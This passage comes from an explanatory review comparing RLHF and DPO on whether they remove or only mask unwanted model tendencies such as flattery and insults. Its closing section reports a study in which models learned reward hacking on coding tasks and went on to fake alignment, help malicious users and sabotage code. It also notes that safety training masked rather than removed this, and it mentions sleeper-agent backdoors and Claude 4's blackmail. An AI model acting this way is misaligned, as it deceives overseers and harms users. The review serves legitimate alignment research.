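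The model also has to produce the insult during training. If it writes one answer to each of 60,000 prompts, a type of insult that appears once in 1,000 answers will appear about 60 times. One that appears once in a million answers has only a 6% chance of appearing. A tendency that depends on an unusual kind of prompt may never appear, even if it is common on those prompts. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, which survived reinforcement learning, are an extreme case.

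RLHF's advantage is clearest when a program can recognise every bad answer. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO on a task that required a fixed output format. With a weak KL penalty, DPO's outputs often broke the format. GRPO's outputs always followed it, even with no KL penalty, because any sampled output that broke the format received a reward of −1. Flattery and subtle prejudice are much harder to recognise reliably.

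### Imperfect reward models and language models

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when one of the models can't represent what it needs to. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and judge each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the language model represent the optimum? | Result |
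|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can be better |

RLHF has the advantage over DPO when the language model is weaker than the reward model, because it can use an accurate reward to find the best model it can reach. When the reward model is weaker, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use one.

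Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weakened language model, and a version of DPO that uses newly sampled answers did better with the weakened reward model.

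With limited data, they expect DPO to be at a disadvantage even if both models are powerful enough. A reward model scores finished answers, while a language model has to choose each token according to how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. That depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so a simple reward can require a complicated language model.

They prove this for an artificial task with two-token answers, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, but DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the difference is a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. The reward model needs a training method designed to look for a few important features, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find them. In experiments with 1,000 to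 9,000 pairs, though, an ordinary reward model also learned preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose answers have separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The table shows the share of answers that were safe, and how helpful the answers were compared with those of a published model.

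| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO after that SFT | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after SFT on general instructions | 99.5% | 1.69 |

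Changes to the data closed almost all of the safety gap between DPO and RLHF without changing the DPO loss, so comparing only the second row with the last would overstate RLHF's advantage in suppressing unsafe answers. The difference in helpfulness remained.

PPO's lead was larger in programming. On a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it wrote meaningless code and solved none. But on the introductory problems in a second set, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, and three adjustments, including much larger batches, raised it to 44.4%. A comparison between PPO and DPO can therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned each one.

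Ivison and colleagues compared the methods across more kinds of data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a model trained with SFT, and used the same five preference datasets for DPO and for PPO's reward models. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in programming, 1.3 higher in reasoning and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

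The safety result comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, in which volunteers chat with two models and choose the better answer. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Training on these choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points, and DPO scored higher on three. Safety depended much more on the preference data than on the method.

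### DPO on new answers

DPO can use data generated during training instead of a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or a program scores them, and DPO trains the model on a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer. Iterative DPO does the same in rounds. These methods keep the DPO loss but use on-policy data and usually a reward model, so comparing them with ordinary DPO can show which part of RLHF matters.

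Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with online DPO, using Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the same human preferences that ordinary DPO used. For online DPO, the language model generated 25 summaries of each post, and those with the highest and lowest reward model scores became a training pair. Both methods used the same loss, settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online DPO. Running online DPO after ordinary DPO improved the model further, without new human judgements.

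They then tested several explanations. Adding enough prompts to nearly triple the online data made almost no difference, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the amount of data. Both methods used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a weaker penalty couldn't explain it either. The reward model did predict held-out human preferences better than the DPO-trained model, and a reward model much smaller than the language model worked about as well as one of equal size.

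Swamy and colleagues conclude that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model learns the simpler task from the preference data, and further training then only has to find a language model that the reward model scores highly. They describe this as the explanation with the least evidence against it, not as proven.

Two other studies compare possible causes of the gap. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of fixed data could explain it on its own. Training on fixed data made models better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, used controlled experiments to identify the separate preference model as a key reason iterative DPO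 succeeds. If so, ordinary DPO could gain some of the benefit by learning from such a model's estimates instead of simple labels, and Zhang proposes a method that does this.

But a separate scoring model can't be the whole explanation. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave every version of DPO the same source of scores and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers. In the fixed version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the answers before DPO training began. The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and conversation. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval.

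| Training | Model that writes the answers | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO, fixed answers | The original model | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, partly online | Updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO, online | Updated every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | Updated every step | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Online DPO did as well as GRPO, and updating every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating every step. This suggests that most of the difference between ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning in this experiment comes from the answers used in training rather than the loss. On conversational tasks, some of the gain may come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured long answers, although AlpacaEval corrects for length.

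The gap matters for unwanted tendencies because fixed answers stop matching what the model writes as training changes it. If early training replaces one insult with another, a fixed dataset still contains only the first. A model that keeps writing new answers during training will soon produce the second, and the scoring model can give that answer a low score.

### What these comparisons measure

Most of these experiments measured the quality of answers. Swamy and colleagues measured it by a judge's preferences, and Lanchantin and colleagues by preferences and correct solutions. A model could improve on both measures and still insult people as often as before when given prompts that bring out insults.

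Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both measured unwanted behaviour, but their safety scores cover only the first test of removal, whether the behaviour is rare on ordinary prompts. They didn't retrain the models to see how quickly unsafe answers returned, or look for the tendency in the models' internal activity. PPO's score of 99.5% and iterative DPO's 99.9% could each reflect removal or masking.

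Liu and colleagues came closer to answering this question by trying to reverse the political opinions of models trained with DPO and GRPO, but their averages don't separate the two methods.

### How far each method moves a model

If direct tests of removal are missing, the distance a model moves might offer a clue. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO for teaching a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. GRPO had no KL penalty and rewarded only correct answers. When they tested the trained model on unrelated skills, those skills had hardly declined with GRPO as the model improved at the new task, while SFT caused much more forgetting for the same improvement.

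The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the size of the weight changes as a predictor only in the image experiment, where it did much worse.

The paper compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out why GRPO moves the model less. GRPO and a second method trained on the model's own answers, but the second learned only from correct ones. SFT and SimPO trained on fixed data, and SimPO also learned from incorrect answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers moved the model less and caused less forgetting, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Using the model's own answers therefore mattered more than learning from incorrect ones.

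The experiment used SimPO rather than DPO. SimPO has no reference model, and the incorrect answers in its training data came from a different model, so the result shows only that a method related to DPO can change a model a lot when the data is off-policy.

SFT can also cause little forgetting with the right data. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

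### Why staying close can preserve bad habits

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, on-policy training with a reward of 1 or 0 leads to the model closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. That model keeps the starting model's relative odds of any two correct answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with flattery 6% of the time, correctly without flattery 3% of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. If the reward depends only on correctness, the closest fully correct model flatters the user 67% of the time. SFT on correct answers without flattery would move the model further from its starting point, but would teach it not to flatter on that question.

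The process that protects useful skills therefore also protects any habit that the reward ignores. Forgetting an unwanted tendency could be a benefit, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested only abilities that a developer would want to keep. OpenAI's midtraining study is consistent with this account, since differences in what models had read about AI still affected their answers to some questions after SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

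On-policy training doesn't always preserve a model's abilities, though. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on conversations alone, accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on its own answers evidently didn't keep the model close enough to its starting point to protect an unrelated skill. A strong reward for pleasing conversation might also suppress or strengthen other habits.

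### Sparse weight updates

Changes in the weights give a different picture of how far each method moves a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
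|---|---|---|
| SFT | Several | 6–15% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| PPO | A 7B Mistral model for mathematics | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

By this measure, DPO changes no more of a model than PPO or GRPO does. The models differ in size, data and length of training, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But it doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning changes a network extensively while DPO only adjusts it.

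The source of the data again made a large difference. DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike those the model had learned to write, while SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and another limit on update size from GRPO lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a smaller update may disappear in rounding. When the researchers repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

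The two explanations are compatible. Training on familiar answers requires only small updates, and rounding then erases many of them. An unchanged weight therefore suggests that the update was small, not that training can't reach that part of the network. The weights that did change were also spread across nearly every layer. The count of unchanged weights can't show whether a tendency has gone, and neither can the small size of the weight changes in GPT-2.

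### Masking by RLHF

The clearest recent example of RLHF masking a tendency involves one that the model learned from reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used either synthetic documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, earning rewards without properly completing the tasks.

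The cheating also generalised to worse behaviour. The model pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code when working as a programming agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave it RLHF safety training with ordinary conversational prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

A likely reason is that RLHF can penalise only what the model does during training. A model answering a user's question has little opportunity to sabotage a codebase, so even a reward model that could detect sabotage has none to penalise. More varied safety training did reduce the misalignment. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of Claude 4's blackmail.

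MacDiarmid and colleagues also prevented the problem, either by stopping the cheating or by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to wider misalignment.

This misalignment didn't come from pretraining, although the model must have relied on pretraining for its concepts of sabotage and pretence. A tendency learned in pretraining might respond differently to the same safety training. The experiment didn't include DPO, so it can't show which method masks more. DPO on pairs of conversational answers would have the same gap in its prompts, and it couldn't reveal new bad answers even on the prompts it covered.
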